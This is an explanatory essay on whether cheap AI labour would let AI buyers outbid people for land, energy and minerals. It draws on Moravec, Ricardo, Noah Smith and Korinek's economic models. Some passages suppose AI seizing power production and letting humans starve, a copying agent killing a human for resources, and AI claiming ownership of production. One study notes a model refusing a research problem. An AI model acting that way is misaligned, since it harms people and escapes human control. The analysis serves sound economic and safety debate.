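# Would AI systems that work more cheaply than humans take over land and raw resources, and could humans stop it by refusing to sell?

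## What is the claim and where does it come from?

If AI systems come to do all work more cheaply than people, they or the companies that run them may outbid people for land, energy and minerals. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1990s, and economists have since put versions of it into models. It rests on the difference between goods that people can make more of and goods that they can't. Factories can build more cars, and cheap machine labour would make them cheaper, but anyone who wants more land in a particular valley has to get it from whoever has it now.

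Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and, as its fifth step, a conclusion:

1. AI systems, including robots, do every kind of work more cheaply than people do.
2. Anyone who has one such system can copy it, so the number of AI workers grows until one more would no longer pay for itself.
3. Production still needs fixed resources: inputs whose supply investment cannot expand much, such as land, minerals or sunlight.
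4. Fixed resources go to the highest bidder.
5. AI buyers bid so high that people can no longer afford what they need to live.

An AI buyer here is whoever bids for resources on behalf of AI production. Today that is a company, but in some scenarios it is an AI system with legal standing. In economics, a producer has an absolute advantage in a job if it needs fewer inputs than another producer to do it. The argument's premise is that AI has an absolute advantage in everything, and its conclusion is that people can no longer afford to live. Most of the dispute is about whether that conclusion follows from the rest of the argument.

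### The argument on one farm

On a wheat farm with a fixed area of land, more workers produce a bigger harvest, but each additional worker adds less than the one before because they all share the same land. The figures below are invented.

| Workers | Harvest (tonnes a year) | Added by the last worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 105 | 5 |
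| 6 | 107 | 2 |

The right-hand column gives the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. In a competitive market, this determines what the input is paid. Suppose three people work the farm. If one left, the harvest would fall by 20 tonnes, so the farmer will pay nobody more than 20. He cannot pay much less, since a neighbour with a similar farm would hire the worker away. The three wages total 60 tonnes, and the remaining 30 tonnes of the harvest are the land rent, the yearly payment for using the land as distinct from its sale price. The farmer keeps this rent if he owns the land and pays it to a landlord if he is a tenant.

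Every worker also needs upkeep, which is what the worker must consume to keep working. In this example, a person's upkeep is 10 tonnes a year, which covers food and shelter. The three farmhands earn twice that.

Now a machine comes on the market that does one person's work and needs power and hardware worth 2 tonnes of wheat a year. The farmer keeps adding machines as long as each brings in at least its upkeep, and stops at six. Competing machine makers who can copy their product freely cannot charge more than cost, so the six machines take 12 tonnes in total. The harvest is 107 tonnes, which leaves 95 tonnes for land rent, up from 30. Hiring a person would now be worth 2 tonnes a year to the farmer, but a person needs 10 tonnes to stay alive.

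People who tried to rent a farm and work it by hand would be outbid. Four people would harvest 100 tonnes and need 40 to survive, leaving at most 60 to offer a landlord, while a bidder with machines can offer 95.

So far the premises support the claim, but the amount of wheat left for people has not fallen. Before the machines came, the three farmhands and the landowner shared 90 tonnes. Now 95 tonnes remain after machine upkeep. The farm could feed slightly more people than before, but all of the wheat belongs to the landowner. Whether the former farmhands eat depends on whether they own a share of the land or have some other claim on its rent, for example through a tax.

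The example is favorable to humans in one respect, because the machines grow wheat, which people can eat. An AI buyer might get more value from the field by covering it with solar panels. The landowner would then receive rent in money and buy food grown elsewhere, on land that other AI buyers also want.

### Use, income and title

"AI takes the land" can mean that AI uses the land, that AI or its owners receive the income from it, or that AI holds title to it. Title means legal ownership, as distinct from a lease or control in practice. These can happen separately, as the farm example shows.

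Machines already work every hectare of the farm. If the family that owned the farm before still owns it, the family collects 95 tonnes a year and only enough goes to the machines to keep them running, so AI gains no wealth from the land it uses.

Income from land can shift even if its ownership doesn't change. The hire price of 2 tonnes depends on competition among machine makers. A single company that controlled all the machines could charge much more, and would then collect much of the 95 tonnes as hire fees without owning any land.

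Ownership of land changes hands when the owner sells it or loses it to a court, a state or somebody stronger. A buyer makes one payment now and gets the rent from every later year. An AI company could own land that AI systems don't use. For example, it could buy a farm as an investment and lease it to people who like growing vegetables.

Expensive land therefore hurts tenants but benefits owners. In the argument, human survival is at risk only for people who have nothing but their labour to sell, unless owners also sell their land and then spend all the proceeds.

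### Moravec's two versions

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, saw this difference between workers and owners early. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that something more efficient can always displace a worker, but "in the present legal system, owners remain unless they sell out". He expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. The danger he described in that essay was a shortage of money rather than of land. Robots would run farming and manufacturing, and nearly all people would earn their living by entertaining one another. Robots buy no entertainment, so money would pile up in the automated industries. Prices of food and goods would plummet, but people still couldn't afford them. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could buy.

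Shareholders would escape this, since dividends do not depend on having a job. Moravec thought the majority without shares would not accept living under a hereditary class of owners and would vote to change the system. He preferred to do this through pensions. Governments would tax robot companies and pay the money to citizens, lowering the retirement age step by step "towards birth". He also mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a shorter version of the essay, Moravec (1994) repeated that there was no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, which would be one of the few advantages people kept. But he thought communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, and he expected high taxes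 on large plants on Earth to push much heavy industry into space.

The version about resources appeared in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998). Much of its later fame came from Bill Joy, a founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who quoted the passage at length in his Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) and called it a textbook dystopia.

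Moravec began the passage with the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continent to North America, placental mammals came south and displaced almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He wrote that superior robots would affect people in the same way in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could not afford the necessities of life would die out. The harm would be an unintended result of robot industries bidding against each other, with people hardly taking part in the bidding.

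Moravec immediately added that people probably had some breathing room, because no market is completely free. Governments collect taxes, and by using coercion wisely, they could support human populations "in high style" on what robots produce, perhaps for a long time. His claim therefore describes what competition would do without government intervention, which he expected.

The two versions can be reconciled, because cheap labour lowers the price of anything that takes mostly labour to make and raises what bidders will pay for the land and energy that go into it. The price of food could rise or fall, since growing it takes labour as well as land and energy. The marsupial comparison is weaker support, because the marsupials had no deeds to their territory, no courts and no tax office, which Moravec thought would delay the outcome for people. The 1998 passage also omits who owned the matter,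 energy and space before their price went up. By Moravec's 1993 reasoning, those owners would remain until they sold.

Moravec's synopsis of his book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". He thought people could arrange a comfortable retirement before humanity faded away, and he was not calling for a stop. Joy was far more alarmed, though he worried most that robots and engineered organisms could copy themselves. The economist Anton Korinek formally modeled the argument about resources in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), in which people and machines both draw on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

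### How cheap is AI work now?

The premise that AI does all work more cheaply than people is false as of October 2026. AI is cheaper for some work done at a computer, but even there the best measurements conflict.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), in which 24 human experts and a range of AI models worked on eight problems in AI research, with at least two experts on each problem. Everyone had the same budget of computing time. Both the people and the models only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The size of the advantage in computing time is uncertain, with an estimated factor of 2.3 and a 95% interval from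 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one of the eight problems, so its result covers only seven. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, which much paid work does not have.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got a result much less favourable to AI in July (METR 2026). It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers cut the time it takes to train a small language model. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had AI agents try to improve on an existing record and estimated their "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent would deliver more than a person paid the same amount. The estimates ranged from zero to about $3,000,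 depending on the model.

METR stresses that its price for human work is rough, and its agents probably wasted money, since running experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thought cheaper experiments would not have changed the expenditure horizon dramatically and would probably not have raised the agents' largest speedup. The news site The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric* that the two best agents achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, and that METR had not tested the newest models then available.

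The results may differ because Opus 5.5 is newer than anything METR tried, and because the problems were different. The speedrun had been through 78 rounds of improvement before METR's agents started, whereas the *TasteVal* problems were new, and new problems still have easy gains. METR generally finds that agents beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones, so a firm deciding whether to replace its staff needs to know how they compare on both.

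Neither figure is the full price of having AI do a job. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test on 690 office tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of them at about 21 cents per task. It also took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 3.9% of cases, and the 21 cents doesn't include paying someone to catch these errors. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) points out that the return on an AI agent depends on how much human checking it needs, which can differ between agents of similar accuracy. We also can't assume that the price of a finished task will keep falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the cost of AI services adjusted for quality, found too little data on completed tasks to tell whether their price is rising or falling.

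All of this is work done on a computer. The farm needs somebody to drive the harvester and mend the fence, and none of these studies estimates the cost of a robot that can do either. A robot's upkeep includes repairing or replacing its body as it wears out.

AI systems own nothing today. In 2026, companies buy or lease the land, power and hardware for AI in their own names. Moravec noticed that this could change without anyone granting rights to a machine. Company law lets a corporation own property and sign contracts, and he expected that some corporations would one day run with no human staff. Such a corporation could buy the wheat farm unless a law against AI ownership prevented it. Software would then control the land, the corporation would hold title to it, and human shareholders could still receive the rent.

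## Does comparative advantage guarantee humans a living?

Economists often answer arguments like Moravec's with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less other output to do that job than another producer would. Even somebody who is worse than everyone else at every job has a comparative advantage in one of them, and so has something to trade.

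A May 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib illustrates comparative advantage with the weavers of Lancashire in the 1800s. A master weaver could do all of his apprentice's tasks twice as fast. But each hour he spent winding yarn onto bobbins took an hour away from the loom, where only he could keep up the pace the merchant demanded. So the apprentice wound bobbins all day and kept his job, even though the master could wind them faster.

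If people are to AI what the apprentice was to the master, they will still have work when AI does everything better, but this doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

### Bread and tools

Suppose a person and an AI system with a robot body each have a plot of land, where they can make either bread or tools. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Loaves per hour | Or tools per hour | What one loaf costs |
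|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | half a tool |
| AI | 10 | 100 | 10 tools |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, since it bakes 5 times as fast as the person and makes tools 100 times as fast. But for each loaf it bakes, it gives up 10 tools that it could have made in the same time. The person gives up only half a tool per loaf, so she has the comparative advantage in bread and should bake.

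Suppose each works ten hours a day. Without trade, the person bakes for eight hours and makes tools for two, which gives her 16 loaves and 2 tools. The AI spends five hours on each and makes 50 loaves and 500 tools. With trade, the person bakes for all ten hours and sells 3 of her 20 loaves to the AI for 9 tools. She now has 17 loaves and 9 tools, which is more of both. The AI has to bake only 47 loaves to have its usual 50. It uses the 18 minutes this saves to make 30 more tools. After trading 9 tools for the bread, it is 21 tools ahead.

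Any price between half a tool and 10 tools per loaf would leave both of them better off. Comparative advantage alone doesn't determine the price within that range, although most of the person's gain depends on it.

### Unlimited copies

The AI buys bread from the person because it has only ten hours in its day. Suppose anyone can copy the AI, and each copy needs 1 loaf an hour for power and hardware. Someone who wants more tools can now run another copy while the first one keeps baking. Competition brings the price of hiring an AI for an hour down to its upkeep, as it did for the machines on the wheat farm.

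The person bakes 2 loaves an hour. An AI bakes 2 loaves in a fifth of an hour, at a cost of 0.2 loaf, so no employer will pay her more than 0.2 loaf an hour. Her comparative advantage is still in baking, because she would earn only 0.01 loaf an hour making tools. She makes one tool an hour, and an AI makes one in a hundredth of an hour. But if food, clothing and shelter cost her 5 loaves a day, she would have to bake for 25 hours a day to pay for them. She could earn a living in ten hours a day only if an AI hour cost at least 2.5 loaves instead of 1.

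If she tried to rent a plot and work for herself, an AI buyer would outbid her, as on the wheat farm. An AI bakes 10 loaves an hour and needs 1 for upkeep, so the buyer can offer the landlord up to 9 loaves an hour. She can offer at most the 2 she bakes.

The land she would take up also makes her less attractive as an employee. The wage of 0.2 loaf assumes that she works beside the machines without using any of their space. If hiring her meant keeping an AI off the plot for an hour, the employer would lose money even if she worked for free.

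One reader of *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on AI and employment, commented that the goods people want will probably get cheaper too, so what matters is whether prices fall faster than wages. In the example, the answer depends on the product. When AI makes both goods, a loaf trades for 10 tools, and an hour's wage buys 2 tools, twice as many as the person could make herself in an hour. But the same wage buys only a tenth of the bread she could bake in an hour on her own land, which is not enough to feed her.

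If she owns the plot, she can rent it out for as much as 9 loaves an hour and stop baking.

Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem behind comparative advantage, which is that traders do no worse than they could with their own resources alone. They can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off and live off what they have. A landowner who can bake 2 loaves an hour by herself never has to settle for less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything to a person without land, because she can produce nothing alone.

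The theorem also compares trade only with no trade at all. Farmhands who live on wages depend on landowners to hire them. If the landowners find cheaper workers, the farmhands can end up worse off than before, even though the theorem still holds.

### Noah Smith's doctor and engineer

The economist Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs (*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, 2024).

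Smith imagines a unit of computing power that produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. If the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200.

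The AI can't do both jobs because computing power is limited. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, a limit that binds one producer but not the other. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because there is only one of him. A shortage of computing power likewise limits AI but not people, whose brains and muscles need no chips. People do need energy, though, and Smith wrote in 2024 that a shortage of it would not protect human jobs.

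He expects humans to be paid well, not just paid something, because he thinks AI would make society very rich. If the economy grew by 10% or 20% a year, average income could reach $10 million in today's money, and people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor. This argument goes well beyond comparative advantage. It depends on what people will want to buy, and it requires that the income reach people who want human doctors and hairdressers.

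Several readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that the argument holds however abundant AI becomes, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on what AI does best, so it gives up more by using AI for anything else.

That reply fails if people can always get more computing power at a steady price. Suppose that another unit costs $50. A clinic can then buy a new unit and get $1,000 of medicine out of it, without having to outbid an engineering firm for an existing one. Other clinics can do the same, so none of them will pay more than $10 for a human doctor, who does a fifth as much as one unit. What engineers can do with their computing power makes no difference to the clinic, because engineering firms can buy more too.

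So Smith's case depends on how hard it is to make more chips. He thought it was very hard, citing Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less, so he inferred that something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing power.

The blogger Steve Newman questioned this in an email exchange he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). He wrote that even if each new factory costs more than the last, the world can presumably keep building them, and if the newest kind becomes too expensive, it can build more of the previous kind. Smith agreed. Rock's Law may explain why computing power is scarce at any given moment, but it doesn't show that the scarcity will last.

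### Work that doesn't pay enough

Smith's critics mostly accept that comparative advantage would still apply, but they deny that it would provide a living. When James Pethokoukis (2022) raised the argument in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek answered that the theory shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough for both to live on. Once AI can do all human work, he said, people could still work, but their wages might fall too low to live on.

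Charles Dillon likewise argues in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to get the most output, but not what anyone earns. He points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78%, or about a billion people, cannot afford a healthy diet, even though they all have a comparative advantage in something. African poverty has many causes and is poor evidence of what AI will do to wages elsewhere, but it shows that people can have something to trade and still not have enough to eat.

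Newman's objections are more practical. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (2024), he argued that economists' examples leave out factors that can safely be ignored when people trade with each other. One is quality. A patient won't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, and a company won't want a human driver if AI drives more safely. Another is the effort of hiring. An AI might finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, let alone find that person and agree on a price. Even where people could still be useful, the work might change too fast for them to keep up.

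The objection about quality is weaker than it looks, because people often accept a worse service for a lower price. But Newman noticed that most jobs use something valuable besides labour. A driver needs a van, and a surgeon needs an operating theatre. If AI gets more out of the same van, employing a human driver costs the company part of what the van could have earned, even if he works for free, so a lower wage doesn't solve the problem. The same applies to the plot of land in the example.

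Smith had partly conceded this in his original post. He wrote that AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He gave two loosely similar cases. Agribusiness takes most of the water from the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves local households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. But he expected most governments to step in before AI starved anyone, either by limiting its use of resources or by taxing its owners.

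Newman replied that this is a different argument. Smith had started with an economic principle under which people would always find work, and ended with a prediction that governments wouldn't let people starve. That prediction may well be right, but comparative advantage doesn't support it.

In their emails, Smith and Newman found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Both accepted that people would have plenty of work if a natural shortage, or a legal limit on the energy that data centres use, held back the number of AIs. They also accepted that people would not need work if they shared in the wealth, for example through public ownership of natural resources. If none of these conditions held, a large part of the population could become destitute. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman doubted that any serious natural shortage would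 arise.

Smith reposted his essay in 2026 with a new introduction and complained that most readers had taken him to promise good jobs for everyone. He had said only that good jobs were possible, and that one way to get them was a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. He now wrote, in terms very close to Moravec's, that the main danger is less that AI will take all the jobs than that "it'll gobble up all the land and energy".

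He therefore favours laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can take, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. He doesn't want to stop their construction altogether, and he quoted his warning about energy again in a post titled *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. The conditions were already in the 2024 essay, so his emphasis has changed more than his view. Still, the best-known defender of comparative advantage doesn't think it will protect people by itself.

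### The AI that looks for prime numbers

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI with goals that conflict with ours could then gain more from many years of trade than from attacking us. Trade can keep the peace this way only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein point out that land and other resources can't sustain trade for long, since an AI that has bought them all has no further reason to trade, so human labour has to stay valuable.

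Their example is an AI that cares about discovering prime numbers above all else. It is better than people at every job involved in building and maintaining itself, and much better at finding primes. There are infinitely many primes, so it never finishes. The AI can make unlimited copies of itself, but each copy needs chips to run on, and chips are scarce. Any chip time used to steer a maintenance robot is unavailable for finding primes. The AI therefore finds more primes if it hires people to look after its servers and pays them with something that takes little chip time to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

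In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib said that in this model people stay useful for longer the more capable the AI is, because it loses more primes for each chip it uses on something else. Prime numbers suit this argument well because there are always more to find. An AI with a goal it could complete, such as curing every known disease, would eventually have chips to spare for sweeping its own floors.

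The arrangement depends on which resource runs short. Salib and Goldstein require one that the AI always wants more of and that human workers hardly use. Chips meet both conditions, but energy fails the second because human workers need it to live. If electricity limits the AI, it will maintain its own servers, since this takes less energy than keeping a human worker alive. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

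The argument is weak because factories can turn energy, minerals and land into more chips. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, raised this in a discussion with Salib and Goldstein. He argued that standard economics assumes a workforce that is roughly fixed or grows slowly, whereas companies can produce AI workers like any other product. If somebody can build the hardware for another AI whenever a task needs doing, he argued, people would soon lose even their comparative advantage. Strictly, they would keep it, as the baker does at 0.2 loaves an hour, but Herd is right that it might soon be worth too little to live on.

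A reader's comment on *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a post that builds on the prime-number example, illustrates the problem. Two people live on a desert island with just enough food for two. Neither has a reason to kill the other, and each gains from the other's work. Now suppose one of them is an alien who can split into two copies. Once the alien is more productive than the human, it would do better to kill the human and use the food for a second copy. The post's author replied that the alien might still hold back if it risked injury in the fight. If so, the human would survive because of that risk rather than because of the gains from trade.

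Econlib argues that the chip shortage may last a long time, if not forever, because chips are approaching physical limits. It estimates that manufacturers could pack transistors at most about 140 times more densely than today, at which point each one would be as small as a carbon atom. By comparison, the cost of running an AI system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

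But even if chips stopped improving, people could still build more of them. AI companies that wanted more computing power would have to do this, and they would need more electricity and buildings to run the extra chips. That would increase competition for resources that people also need.

Even with a lasting chip shortage, people could be paid poorly. Filan pointed out to Salib that comparative advantage is compatible with wages below subsistence, and Salib agreed. If far more people want the jobs than the AI needs, he said, the wage falls to almost zero "and everybody dies". Filan also doubted that an AI could always explain the work. Its server racks might be so finely tuned that explaining to a person how to clean them would take more effort than the AI would need to clean them itself. Salib agreed that this kind of effort can prevent a trade that would otherwise benefit both sides.

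### Why horses lost their jobs

Horses are the standard example of workers whom comparative advantage didn't save. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how the economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1966 as a warning to human workers. In 1910 horses were indispensable for farming, transport and war. By 1960 machines had replaced them in all three, and the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%.

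Smith argues that horses lost a competition for resources. They were still good at pulling things, and their food had become cheaper. But their stables took up urban land, and looking after them took people's time. Once motor vehicles arrived, owners could make better use of both. Cheaper food didn't help the horses, so even if AI makes everything cheaper, that may not protect humans.

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, thinks people are unlikely to go the same way. He accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a high wage, but gives three other reasons for optimism.

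Tabarrok argues that engines were about 100 times better than horses at every job horses did, whereas AI might do the work of 1,000 human programmers but only 2 human economists. In that case AI is an imperfect substitute for people, and having more of it makes an extra person more productive, because that person frees AI for the work it does best. He notes that even university graduates are imperfect substitutes for workers without degrees. But he concedes that people might produce more and still earn less if AI made their products cheap enough.

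The bread example suggests that this concession is large. The AI there is 5 times better at one job and 100 times better at the other, so it is an imperfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense, but the human wage is still 0.2 loaf. Engines were probably not perfect substitutes for horses either. A horse could find its own food, recover from small injuries and walk home without a driver, and no engine of the time could do any of that.

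Tabarrok's next reason is that people can use new technology, such as tractors, and horses can't. Food has become far cheaper, but farmers still earn a good living because machines let each of them grow much more. AI will bring many inventions, and he expects them to raise what people can produce.

This helps only if the inventions help people more than they help AI. Suppose a better oven triples everyone's output, so the person makes 6 loaves an hour and the AI makes 30. An hour of her work is still worth a fifth of an AI hour. If an AI hour still costs 1 loaf, her wage is still 0.2 loaf an hour. But the most an AI buyer can pay for the plot has risen from 9 loaves an hour to 29, so the whole gain goes to the landowner.

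History seems to favour Tabarrok, though the evidence comes from competition between humans. Over the past few centuries, growing populations and better transport have exposed less skilled workers to competition from many millions of people who were better than them at everything, yet the less skilled workers' wages rose. Tabarrok attributes this mainly to new technology and investment, which outpaced growth in the number of workers. However, AI could work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, which human competitors couldn't do because they needed food and housing.

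Tabarrok's remaining reason is that people own the AI, so they will receive the income from it and spend part of it on things that other people make or do. The owners of the first tractors and lorries spent their gains on goods that horses couldn't provide, but people are more adaptable than horses, and some buyers want a human for the job. Spectators still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades.

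This is his best argument, because there are some things AI can't supply at any price, such as a game between two humans. It is hard to estimate how many people could live on such work. Dillon also expects demand for human entertainers, athletes and companions, but he observes that people still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than before. Since 1890, the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide and by 90% in Europe.

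It also matters that the owners are human. Smith worries that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. The income would then go to AI systems, which would have little use for hairdressers. Salib and Goldstein mention that AI trained on human writing might come to prefer humans for certain tasks, but they call this speculative.

Horses owned no property, so when the land under a stable became more valuable for other uses, the horse's owner decided what to do with it and kept the money. A person who owns her house can refuse to sell it, or sell it and keep the money herself.

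## What would cheap machine labour do to wages and land rents?

On the wheat farm, machines cut the value of a person's work to 2 tonnes a year and more than tripled the land rent. A model Korinek presented in 2018 extends this to a whole economy. Unlike in the farm example, the numbers of people and machines depend on what each can afford, and either can own the land.

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), Korinek treats people and machines alike in his model because both work and need upkeep. Both also use resources to increase in number.

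### The wage formula

The economy makes a single good, which feeds people and keeps machines running:

Output = T^a × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1 − a)

T is the amount of the fixed resource, called land for short. Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am measure how much work each person or machine does. The sum in brackets is the total work that goes into production, called effective labour. The exponent a is between 0 and 1 and, in a competitive market, equals the share of output that landowners receive as rent.

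As on the farm, owners add machines until a machine's marginal product equals its upkeep, sm. A person does Ah/Am times as much work as a machine, so her marginal product is Ah/Am times as large, and this sets her wage:

Human wage = sm × Ah/Am

If a machine costs 0.1 a year to run and does as much work as a person, nobody will pay the person more than 0.1 a year, however much she needs to live on. If the machine does twice as much work as she does, the limit is 0.05. She can live on her wage only if she does at least as much work per unit of upkeep as the machine does.

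The amount of land doesn't appear in the formula. If a country doubled its land, wages would rise at first. But owners would then add machines until the last one again produced only its upkeep, and the whole gain would end up as rent. An invention that helps people and machines equally, like the better oven, has the same effect. Workers gain in the long run only if machines become more expensive to run or people become more productive relative to machines.

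The formula rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that machine work can fully substitute for human work, which rules out customers who insist on a human. The second is that manufacturers have had time to build enough machines to meet demand. Until they have, wages can be higher than the formula predicts.

### Output, rent and population in numbers

To see who gets the output, we can set a to 1/2 and T to 1, and assume a machine does as much work as a person. A machine's upkeep is 0.1 and a person's is 0.4. These figures are invented and the units are arbitrary, so 6.25 people could stand for 6.25 million.

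| | People alone | With machines; people own the land | Machines twice as productive; people own the land | Original machines; machines own the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Land rent | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Human wage | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| People | 6.25 | 8.33 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 16.7 | 42.9 | 100 |

Without machines, people in the model multiply until they have only just enough to live on, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. The talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* similarly describes the centuries before the Industrial Revolution as a time when land was the bottleneck, nearly everybody had just enough for basic necessities, and the lords who controlled the land were the most powerful people.

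In the example, the population stops growing at 6.25. Output is then 2.5, or 0.4 per person, half from wages and half from rent, so these people need the rent from their land to survive even before any machine arrives. A landless population could also survive, but it would be smaller. If only 1.56 people worked the land, an extra worker would add 0.4 to output, and they could live on wages alone.

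With machines, a shrinking human workforce no longer raises the wages of the remaining workers. The number of machines grows until effective labour reaches 25, at which point another unit of work adds only 0.1 to output. If some people die or emigrate, machines replace them, so effective labour stays at 25 and the wage stays at 0.1.

People who own all the land still do well. They collect 2.5 in rent on top of their wages, which is enough to support 8.33 people, a third more than before, with each getting 0.1 from work and 0.3 from land. The machines earn exactly what they consume. Korinek suggests this arrangement can be seen either as people owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke".

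Most people today don't have as many children as they could feed, so it may be more realistic to hold the population at 6.25. If everyone owned an equal share of the land, each person would then have 0.5 a year instead of 0.4, a quarter more, even though machines had halved the wage. If the machines became twice as productive, the wage would halve again to 0.05, but the rent would double to 5 and each person would have 0.85.

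Machines can benefit landowners like this only once they do enough work to cover their upkeep. With the upkeep assumed here, a machine that did less than half a person's work would not do so on land that people had already filled. Below that threshold, every machine leaves less for people to live on, but above it, some machines increase the number of people the land can support.

People who own no land have a wage of 0.1 and need 0.4, so in the long run none of them survive. If machines own all the land and spend the rent on more machines, the number of machines eventually reaches 100. The human wage then falls to 0.05, lower than the formula gives, because rent is now paying for machines whose work doesn't cover their upkeep. Korinek rejects the idea that businesses need people as customers, and concludes that an economy in which machines produce only for other machines could function well.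 If he is right, Moravec's warehouses full of unsold essentials would be at most a temporary problem.

People wouldn't have to own all the land to keep their population from falling, though. Suppose they own 56% of it, and machines own the rest and again spend all their rent on more machines. The model then gives a population of 6.25, the same as before machines existed. The wage is only 0.067, but the rent on each plot has tripled, which makes up for both the lower wage and the lost land.

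These calculations treat everyone's money as pooled. If a tenth of the population held that 56%, the other nine-tenths would have only their wages, and the model would predict starvation alongside great wealth.

### Korinek's long-run proposition

Korinek also asks what happens in a more general version of the model, with many goods, if machines keep becoming more productive. His answer is that both the marginal product of human labour and the number of people fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

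1. People keep all the rent from fixed resources because AI systems have no property rights.
2. AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
3. Human labour is essential for making at least one good that AI systems cannot do without.

Owning property protects people's survival but not their wages. In the numerical example, the wage keeps halving as machines improve, even when people own everything. They can live well because the rent they receive grows faster than their wages shrink.

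Exception 2 is very demanding, because AI systems would have to have no use for any of the land, sunlight, water and minerals needed to grow food. Even if they wanted only the sunlight, they would still bid for farmland.

Human labour qualifies for the exception only if people can do something that AI systems need and cannot do themselves at any cost. Comparative advantage is not enough, since the baker paid 0.2 loaf an hour has it and machines could still bake all the bread without her. If AI can do every kind of work, as the argument assumes, no job meets this condition.

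That leaves ownership as the exception most likely to matter. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a later 2018 version of the model, Korinek identifies the scarcity of resources that nobody can reproduce as the mechanism that endangers humanity. His proposition describes where an economy is heading if machine productivity keeps growing, but it gives no date. Getting there could take a few decades or many centuries.

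### Would land rents have to rise?

Korinek's formula, a Cobb-Douglas function, gives landowners the same share of output however many machines there are. The example sets this share at half, which is probably far too high for a modern economy, but the choice doesn't affect the final wage. If land's share were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, the wage would still end up at 0.1. But after machines arrived, output would grow about 100,000-fold, instead of doubling, before the shortage of land stopped it.

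If land matters less to production, its scarcity takes longer to constrain growth, and landowners end up vastly richer. The formula assumes that landowners' share of output stays constant. As machines multiply, that share would rise if extra machines are a poorer substitute for land than the formula implies, and fall if they are a better one, for example because they can build farms in towers.

In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) disputes that automation must raise rents. People in Song's model buy automated goods and a good in fixed supply, such as housing in a particular place. They also consume a basic resource that is used to make the automated goods. How much they will pay for the fixed good depends on how much of the basic resource remains.

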